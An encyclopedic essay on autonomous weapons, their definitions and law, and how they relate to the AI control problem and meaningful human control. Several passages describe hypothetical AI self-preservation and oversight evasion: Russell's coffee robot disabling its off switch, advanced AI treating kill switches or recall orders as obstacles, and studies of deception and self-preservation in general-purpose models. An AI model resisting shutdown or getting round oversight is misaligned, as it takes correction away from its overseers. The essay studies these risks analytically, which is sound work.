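# Autonomous weapons and the control problem: human control, cyberwar and human rights

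## What an autonomous weapon is, and what the control problem is

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are old and crude, such as landmines. Others carry cameras or radar receivers and can search a wide area for hours. The control problem, a question from artificial intelligence research, is how people can ensure that an AI system acting on its own does what they intend, and that they can correct or stop it when it does not. Diplomats and military lawyers developed the debate about autonomous weapons, and mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists developed the debate about the control problem. Both groups worry about machines acting on people's behalf without anyone choosing the particular act.

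### A definition by function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon by its function. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), it is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon strikes if the readings match a *target profile*, the general sensor pattern it is set to treat as a target. A profile might consist of the infrared signature, speed and direction of one type of military vehicle.

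The person who activates the weapon has therefore chosen a description of targets, and the weapon may hit whatever fits it. The ICRC (2026) concluded in a later position paper that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

The main American definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human", which appeared before "operator" in the 2012 version. The change seems to matter little, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The text may change again, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that directs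 the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The two wordings are now almost the same, and the ICRC adopted the phrase "once activated" in its 2026 paper. But the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense excludes mines and autonomous cyber capabilities from its directive.

The definitions also differ subtly on what it means to select a target. Under the Department of Defense rules, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon picks a tank within it. A missile sent to find any tank of a given model would be autonomous, because a model is too general to count as a specific group. The missile sent against a particular formation is harder to classify under the ICRC's wording, because a commander chose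 the formation but a sensor reading may determine which crew is killed.

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes that the technology can be simple or complex, with or without machine learning.

### Drones, automatic devices and target lists

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks the target and fires, even from thousands of kilometres away. Software that flies the drone between two points does not make it an autonomous weapon either. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation from its definition.

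The line between an autonomous weapon and an automatic device is less obvious. Engineers often reserve "autonomous" for machines that cope with varied surroundings, and call a machine with one fixed response "automatic". The functional definition depends instead on what triggers the weapon. A time bomb is automatic because a person has fixed the place and moment of the explosion, and no sensor reading changes either. A mine is just as simple mechanically, but it counts as autonomous because whoever steps on it triggers it.

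A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The ICRC treats it separately from autonomous weapons because it applies no force itself. That distinction depends on the person actually checking the targets, which the definition does not ensure.

Five cases show how the scale works in practice:

- A landmine is an autonomous weapon for the ICRC, which calls mines "unsophisticated" examples, although the American directive does not apply to them.
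- A ship's close-in defence gun is autonomous when it detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, even if a sailor watches and can halt it.
- A radar-seeking loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area until a radar signal matches its profile and then dives on the source, is autonomous under both definitions.
- A drone that homes in by itself in its last seconds, after a pilot has picked the target, is not autonomous under either definition so long as it only follows that target.
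- Software that lists targets for approval is a decision-support system, however many targets it lists.

The category is very broad, and much of it has caused little alarm. In 2025 the ICRC reported that militaries usually aimed these weapons at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and that an operator supervised almost all of them in real time. Mines were the main exception. The ICRC was concerned that militaries were moving away from these limits, towards swarms, more mobile weapons and a wider range of targets.

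### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role with three phrases. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack. A human *on the loop* can only interrupt a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve nor interrupt an attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09. It equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. The match is imperfect because the Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, even though a person can stop them.

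The phrases also fail to distinguish the power to choose a target from the power to stop an attack. A "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop because an operator selected its target, yet the operator may have no way to call it back after launch. The crew of a defence gun does not choose each target but may be able to stop the firing. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which depends as much on how fast the operators act as on how the machine is designed.

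American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not insist on any one of these arrangements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that the policy does not require a human in the loop. A commander who assesses the area and decides to deploy the weapon may then leave it to operate autonomously. Many critics call for a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force.

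### The control problem

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) set out the core of the control problem long before anyone had built a capable AI system. He began with programs that played checkers. The simplest gave fixed weights to things such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had written it.

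Wiener took this as evidence against the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The programmer had written the learning procedure but no longer had an effective understanding of the strategy it produced.

Wiener then argued that a machine might act so fast that people would understand why it acted as it did only long after it had finished. An off switch is not enough if the operator doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the limbs send the brain no reliable information about their position. In his commercial example, the owner of a bottle factory gives it the wrong goal, maximum output. The factory works as programmed, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

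Wiener therefore warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A badly chosen objective does limited harm if someone notices and corrects it, and a machine that nobody can stop is tolerable if its objective is right, but there is no obvious safeguard when the objective is wrong and nobody can stop the machine.

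Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would come to control the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Its programmers would have to use war games with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival.

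The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He argued that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. He divided the possible remedies into limits on what the machine can do and methods for shaping its goals.

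In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticised the ordinary engineering practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and building it to pursue that objective as well as possible. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. His usual example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so would have a reason to accept correction.

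Wiener described a machine that people fail to correct because it is fast and hard to understand. Bostrom and Russell added the concern that a machine might also act to prevent correction. A system without that tendency can still be dangerous for the reasons Wiener gave.

### Loss of control and misuse

*Loss of control* means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it in time. *Misuse* means that a system does what its operators want, but what they want is wrong. A unit has lost control if it launches a loitering munition to destroy tanks, the munition dives on a farm tractor, and the crew cannot abort the attack. If a commander deliberately gives the munition a target profile that fits ambulances and it destroys one, that is misuse.

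Both parts of the definition of loss of control matter. The Department of Defense uses "unintended engagement" to mean force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a supervisor halts such an engagement after the first shot, it is an error, possibly a fatal one, but the supervisor still has control. The terms also depend on whose intentions are considered. If an enemy hacks a weapon and turns it on its owners, the owners have lost control of it even though it is doing what the enemy intended.

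Loss of control and deliberate misuse need different remedies, and the law has to deal with both. Better testing and a reliable way to abort an attack can reduce loss of control, but they don't stop a commander who wants to kill civilians. A more controllable weapon may even serve that commander better.

### The law of war and human rights law

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties bear directly on autonomous weapons.

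*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful.

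All three require judgements about changing circumstances. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only under certain conditions, such as when soldiers are firing from it. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy but not if it is for personal gain, and the two may look identical to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states, including Canada and the United States, interpret it as a wish to negotiate, while others, including France, interpret it as surrender. The ICRC concludes that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

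In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. The two positions are partly about different abilities, because a weapon may hit its target more precisely than a soldier would and still be unable to tell whether the person it aims at is trying to surrender.

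Because the duties fall on people, it matters when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the last point at which a person can assess whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins, so the ICRC's view is not settled law. On any view, a longer mission over a larger area leaves the user more to foresee.

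Human rights law protects individuals against states. It applies in peacetime and also in armed conflict, alongside the law of war. The two bodies of law differ most on killing. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant because of that person's status, even if the combatant poses no threat at that moment. A police officer may use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life, and must judge the conduct of the particular person. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning in each. Under human rights law, the officer weighs the force against the threat the person poses, while under the law of war a commander weighs harm to bystanders against military advantage. When police or border guards use an autonomous weapon outside an armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law govern every use of force.

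## Whether autonomous weapons are a case of the control problem

Wiener's version of the control problem needed only a machine with a badly chosen purpose and owners who could not stop it in time. An autonomous weapon seems to fit that description, and some people who work on AI safety treat such weapons as an early example of the trouble they expect from more capable machines. Their argument has four steps:

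1. The control problem arises wherever a machine pursues a goal that people specified imperfectly and they cannot correct it in time.
2. An autonomous weapon pursues such a goal, its target profile, and its effects are irreversible.
3. Military competition rewards states that field the weapon before they understand it well.
4. The control problem therefore exists now, without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

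The conclusion depends only on the general definition and the claim about target profiles, not on competition. But if competition works as assumed in the argument, states will run into the problem often and have little incentive to fix it.

### A target profile as a goal

How much the argument proves depends on how broadly control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. People must be able to choose and change their goals. The system they use must sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act, in a continuing loop. The system must also have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit the goal of the whole.

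A loitering munition can fail to meet every condition for control. Its crew may have no way to change the target profile after launch, smoke may blind its sensor, and it may lack the fuel to turn away. When a farm tractor matches a profile meant for tanks, the munition's goal no longer matches the commander's. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

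This supports the argument only weakly, because the definition is so broad. An army whose ordinary artillery cannot reach the enemy also fails to achieve its goals, but few people would call that a control problem. A useful definition has to specify that the machine chooses the particular act.

Russell (2022) described that element in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay about his years in the campaign for a treaty. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. A weapon likewise acts on what its camera sees, which its operator could not have known at launch.

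Comparing autonomous weapons to a chess program overstates what most of them can do, because a chess program searches for moves that help it win. Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, compiled a database of 284 deployed weapons systems and scored each on about 20 capabilities, as Conn (2016) reported in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few, if any, could set goals or make plans. The data are a decade old, but simple weapons of this kind remain in service.

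A munition that compares a radar signal with a stored pattern "pursues a goal" only in a limited sense. Unlike Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it cannot work out that being switched off would defeat its purpose. But in both cases, the description given to the machine can differ from what people intend. The commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars that are lawful targets at that moment, while the stored pattern describes a type of signal. When the pattern and the commander's intention conflict, the munition follows the pattern.

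A mistaken strike is also harder to undo than overproduction in Wiener's bottle factory, because it may already have killed someone. But the phrase "cannot correct in time" does not apply to a weapon such as a ship's defence gun, whose crew may be able to halt it.

Machine learning makes the gap harder to inspect. A programmer can read a hand-written rule about radar frequencies, but a trained image classifier contains no such rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as any other AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that existing machine-learning systems often reach their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways.

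Armies may also tolerate more error than other users. Russell remarked that a self-driving car cannot make any mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards. An army worried about failure can send three weapons, and if their failures are independent, at least one will work 99.2% of the time.

That calculation counts only whether the intended target gets hit. A weapon that fails may land in an empty field or hit a bus, and sending three weapons instead of one triples the expected number of such accidents. An army can therefore improve its success rate while doing more harm to the wrong people. The failures also will not be independent if all three weapons carry the same flawed profile.

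### Pressure to field weapons early

Militaries want to automate quickly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that China and Russia gave 2028–2030 as their target for beginning major automation of their forces. Through its Replicator programme, the Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands or tens of thousands of uncrewed craft within 18 to 24 months.

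Even states in a hurry may not field weapons they don't understand. Maas and colleagues list several things that slow adoption. Armed forces are slow to change how they work, their procurement rules are poorly suited to commercial technology companies, and early systems are often too brittle to be of much use in battle. A conspicuous accident can make a military less enthusiastic for years. Commanders also have their own reason to want predictable weapons, since an unpredictable one may hit their troops.

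These brakes work better on some faults than on others. If a munition misses enemy tanks, the army that launched it suffers and will want the fault repaired. If it hits the tanks reliably but sometimes hits a civilian lorry too, most of the harm falls on other people, so competition gives the army much less reason to repair the fault.

War itself may add to the pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI. They describe three ways this could happen:

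- Armies short of time and resources may deploy AI systems without adequate safety work.
- Weakened governments may hand AI systems more information and authority because they lack capable officials and officers.
- The confusion of war may make it hard to notice that a system is going wrong, to trace the fault, or to intervene.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and decline to quantify it. They judge deployment pressure plausible but "highly conditional". It depends on how much the safety measures would reduce speed and capability, and on whether fighters prefer reliable systems anyway. All three routes also assume that smaller states or armed groups obtain highly capable AI.

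Their claim differs from the four-step argument because it describes war as a condition under which people might lose control of advanced AI systems, some of which might have hidden objectives. It does not require a loitering munition to be an example of such a system. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, similarly calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear instability and risks from advanced AI. One can accept that weapons programmes make AI development more dangerous and still doubt that a weapon is a small-scale case of the control problem.

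### Weapons that do not resist correction

One objection to the analogy between autonomous weapons and the control problem is that today's weapons do not seek power or fight their operators. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contrasts traditional weapons, which have kill switches or human oversight, with a sufficiently advanced AI, which might treat any such mechanism as an obstacle and get around it.

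Many AI safety researchers think this difference is what matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This definition includes systems that are merely unpredictable, but they assess only systems that seek power, because people would find it much harder to recover from a system that resists correction.

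Even for general-purpose AI, the researchers found limited evidence. They examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that they say reflects the quality of the evidence rather than how likely loss of control is. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and the researchers warn that more capable ones may behave differently. This uncertainty about general-purpose models is a reason not to assume that a munition with a pattern-matching sensor has such properties.

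Uuk and colleagues also report a scheme by Stix and others that grades loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard the harm is to interrupt. It calls a mild case that is easy to interrupt a deviation, a severe but interruptible case bounded loss of control, and a severe and persistent case strict loss of control. A munition that destroys an empty tractor is a deviation. A swarm that kills hundreds of people before its batteries run down would be a bounded loss. A strict loss requires a system that keeps going despite efforts to stop it, for example because it resists correction.

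The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, the system works against human oversight. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to the system, because of competition or because they trust it, until they can no longer oversee it in practice. People could plainly lose control of military targeting in this passive way.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims that it already has, and that autonomous systems such as the Pentagon's Project Maven make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. The journalism it cites describes military operators using Maven to identify targets. That makes Maven a decision-support system, whose users may or may not have time to check its output.

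### The empty hangar

Another objection is that people always make the decision to use a weapon. Conn describes what the British Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the autonomous aircraft has decided by itself to go to war. Roff agreed, telling Conn "That's just not going to happen" because people will always make the decision to use these systems.

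The point that people decide to activate an autonomous weapon is a good answer to films in which a military computer wakes up and turns on humanity. It works poorly against Wiener's example, because his factory owner also decided to start the factory. The control problem concerns what a machine does after people have switched it on. In Russell's chess comparison, pressing start is not the same as choosing the moves.

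Roff drew a similar lesson, complaining that talk of a human "in the loop" pushes aside the real difficulties with autonomy. A weapon cannot take over the commander's moral duties, so the commander must still take precautions and judge proportionality in each attack. She also observed that militaries wanted systems that could learn, adapt and change plans while deployed, and that they would give these systems "vaguer tasks". A person who orders a weapon to suppress air defences across a province for a week decides far less in advance than one who orders it to hit a single radar on a particular hill.

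### Running out of fuel

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, accept that people might lose control of a physical weapon but doubt that the result would be catastrophic, because a vehicle can do only limited damage before it needs more fuel, ammunition or maintenance. They compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident and contrast it with software that could copy itself across networks and needs no such supplies.

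The comparison with an industrial accident is fair for a single vehicle, and it explains why a malfunctioning tank does not threaten civilisation. The damage would be limited, but people may still have lost control of the tank. Industrial accidents can also kill many people.

The need for fuel and maintenance is also less reassuring when weapons share software. If 5,000 drones carry the same faulty profile, they may all make the same mistake within an hour, long before any of them needs maintenance. Landmines need no fuel and can remain dangerous for decades, although each explodes only once. Fuel also does not limit how people respond to an attack. Russell mentions that a false alarm could lead to automated retaliation and escalate a conflict. The conflict could then continue after the first weapon runs out of fuel.

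### Cheap swarms that obey

Russell wrote one of the best-known books on the control problem, but his main case against autonomous weapons does not depend on that problem. He came to see the early focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He worries that enormous numbers of these weapons will do exactly what their owners want.

Autonomous weapons do not need a human for each attack, so the number of people available no longer limits how many weapons can be used at once. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) compares them with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole state to support them. According to the paper, a million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. Remotely piloted drones are still limited by labour,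 since flying more of them at once takes more pilots.

Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive to kill a person at close range. A standard shipping container could hold a million of them. He argued that such weapons would be easier to use than nuclear bombs because they would leave buildings standing and could target a group, such as people of one religion or ethnicity. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

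In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded in part by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In the film, an arms company's chief executive presents a tiny drone on stage, and unknown attackers then use it against members of Congress and students. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show how such weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". He had grown frustrated after someone solemnly assured him that there was no risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rebellious computer in the *Terminator* films.

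Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the film "very much science fiction" in an essay that CNAS (2017) excerpted. Mind Matters (2018), a technology news site, quoted the four assumptions he found in the film: governments mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments cannot keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks with them.

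Scharre's objections are serious, but they weaken the film's terrorist plot more than Russell's underlying point. A government that turned a swarm on its own population would not need terrorists to steal or coordinate anything. It would need to build the drones, and its victims would need to lack defences, which is much more plausible for a city's residents than for an army.

### A tyrant's swarm and a careful army's swarm

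Suppose a ruler owns 100,000 small armed drones and a city rises against him. He enters a target profile of men and boys aged 12 to 60, which is one of Russell's examples. The drones work perfectly, killing nobody outside the profile and returning as soon as he recalls them.

Suppose a scrupulous army sends a swarm of drones against an armoured column. Its lawyers have approved the target profile, and its engineers have tested the drones thoroughly on a desert range. By the time the swarm arrives, the column has gone and buses full of refugees are on the same road in heavy rain. The buses fit the profile. The operators see the mistake at once, but the enemy is jamming the radio link, so the abort command does not get through.

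The ruler has no control problem, because he specified what he wanted, got it, and could have stopped it. Better sensors and a more reliable recall command would only make him more dangerous. Other people might restrain him by denying him the drones, building defences or removing him from power. The army has a control problem but no bad intention. Testing in rain, tighter limits on where the drones may strike, or a rule that they stop attacking when they lose contact might have saved the refugees.

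If the two exchange drones, some of the ruler's intended victims may survive because his weapons are now faulty. More control is good only if the person who has it should have it. Relatedly, Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a particular person or group, so one side can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

If the scrupulous army's drones worked perfectly, they would no longer endanger the refugees, but other reasons for concern would remain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than human soldiers do. They still expect more wars, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers takes less political risk in starting one. They argue that this danger grows as the weapons improve. It is neither loss of control nor misuse in the ordinary sense, because it can arise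 even when every machine obeys and no commander orders a crime.

### Whether swarms are a global catastrophic risk

Russell's argument shows how a few people could kill many, but not how many they could kill in practice. To try to answer that, Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an event, or a connected series of events, that kills at least one million people within several years and across at least several regions of the world. They concluded that swarms were unlikely to reach that threshold in the near future.

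Maas and colleagues based part of their reasoning on cost, using an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a small lethal drone might cost $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the bill, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. By comparison, North Korean nuclear warheads cost an estimated $18 million to $53 million each. They thought drone swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though easier to obtain.

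They also doubted that factories could supply enough drones. In 2019, the defence information group Janes forecast that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was far larger, at around five million drones in 2020.

The supply figures are out of date. Replicator's target of thousands or tens of thousands of craft in about two years exceeds the Janes forecast for all attack drones in a decade, although the categories do not match exactly because Replicator includes boats and ground vehicles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also report that Russia and Ukraine have both used loitering munitions in large numbers. The Janes forecast predates their war, so it is a poor guide to what states will buy now.

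Money does not look like the main obstacle either. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. The same sum would buy 80 to 200 Valkyries, uncrewed American combat aircraft that their maker says it can build for $2 million to $5 million each. Two million drones is two-fifths of civilian sales in 2020. The researcher Alexey Turchin suggested that drones would have to cost less than $1 each for fleets on this scale to be viable, but that threshold seems far too strict for a rich state.

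The $100 price is much less reliable, because it describes a hypothetical product. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, and suggested that special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres. Maas and colleagues doubted that such tiny drones could carry enough power and explosive to do much more than reconnaissance. A larger drone could kill, but it would cost more and far fewer would fit in a container.

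Their conclusion still seems reasonable, but the number of drones on the market is not the main reason. An attacker would have to deliver millions of short-range weapons to several parts of the world and get them past defences, and a state that wanted destruction on that scale might already have nuclear weapons. However, the threshold is so high that a swarm that killed 200,000 people in one city would fall well below it. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They also name mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research, and a swarm that works as its operators intend is most dangerous in those cases.

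### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with the control problem is sound for the careful army. Like other AI developers, its engineers must describe what they want in terms a machine can use, and the description may fail in conditions they did not foresee. They also need to be able to intervene before the system does harm. Methods for testing a system in unfamiliar conditions, or for making it stop when it is uncertain, should be useful in both fields.

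Other parts of AI safety research are of little use for autonomous weapons at present. Russell's proposal to keep machines uncertain about human wishes is meant for machines that have an incentive to resist correction, which a radar-seeking munition does not. If operators cannot recall the munition, the cause is probably a missing radio, a jammed signal or a lack of time.

That could change if militaries build the more flexible systems that Roff described. A weapon that plans its own campaign against an air-defence network might treat a recall order as an obstacle to completing its task. Its designers would then need to show both that the radio works and that the weapon would obey the order even if that meant failing at the task.

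## What human control over a weapon requires

Meaningful human control requires people to understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force. Understanding means knowing how the weapon behaves and what is in the area where it will operate. Limiting means fixing in advance what it may attack, where and for how long, or being able to stop it. Being able to recall a weapon is of little use if the operator does not know what it is about to hit. People can answer for an attack if they made an informed decision to launch it and others can hold them to account. Writers disagree about how much of each is required and whether anyone must be watching when the weapon strikes.

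### Control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the group's three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why each target was proposed. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

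The group wanted this control over "individual attacks", and Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped run Article 36, later explained why. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding why, does not supply that control. They derive four elements from these premises:

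- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Particular people are accountable to a known standard.

Engineers and trainers have to build in some of this before a war, and courts and commanders have to enforce some of it afterwards. But the law of war requires precautions for each *attack*, and it does not specify how large or how long an attack may be. If a commander could call a week of strikes across a province one attack, a single judgement would cover them all. Roff and Moyes therefore argue that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and that a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. They do not say how far apart the targets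 of one attack can be.

Horowitz and Scharre based their analysis on weapons already in use. They concluded that control is meaningful if operators make informed, conscious decisions, if they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the attack is lawful, and if designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible.

Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter test from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers. In 2014, ICRAC had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. If no army has ever had this kind of control, lacking it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier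 ones.

This argument is good against requiring full awareness, but weaker against requiring a way to abort. A thrown stone lands within seconds, before the scene has changed much. But the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that hunts radars, can fly for up to nine hours, and almost anything about the scene may change in that time.

People also disagree about whether the standard adds anything to the law. Some see it as a way of designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing rules. Others want a separate requirement that could make a weapon illegal even if its users could obey every other rule. Horowitz and Scharre take no side, but ask what problem would remain with a weapon that met all the existing rules. One answer is that it might still malfunction and kill the wrong people without anyone being responsible.

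### The American alternative

The US Department of Defense used similar words slightly earlier. Its 2012 directive introduced the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) identifies the directive as arguably the first official reference to human control.

A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can influence afterwards, so judgement is not the same as control. The word "appropriate" also lets the required amount of judgement vary, and American diplomats have said that no fixed level suits every context.

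In practice the two standards have much in common. The 2012 directive called for realistic tests against adaptive opponents, safety features in hardware and software, limits on operating time, protection against tampering, a clear interface and trained operators. Horowitz and Scharre treat this list as part of what makes a weapon controllable. The larger difference is who decides what is enough. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out that the 2012 directive let senior officials override its restrictions, so a weapon that failed a review one year might pass later.

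Diplomats have tried many other wordings. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) reproduces a table from the 2018 Geneva talks whose four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns can be combined into 192 phrases, such as "maintaining substantive human participation". Russia complained that "meaningful human control" politicised the discussion. The negotiators have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks that some states had come to find the older phrase too political, and that dropping it did not mean rejecting the idea behind it.

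### Tracking and tracing

None of these wordings explains how a person must be related to a machine to be in control of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their answer on philosophical work on free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a stranger needs help fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

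*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "there are children at the target", and suppose that a unit relies on the system to find out whether P is true:

1. If P were true, the system would indicate that P is true.
2. If P were false, the system would not indicate that P is true.

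The test also covers situations that have not happened, so a good record is not enough to pass it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A target classifier could likewise pass every trial on a desert range by relying on the background instead of the target.

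The system must also respond to the intentions of the people behind it. If a commander learned that there were children at the target and no longer wanted the attack, the weapon's behaviour would have to change. The two philosophers allow for probabilistic systems, so long as someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliably they must respond.

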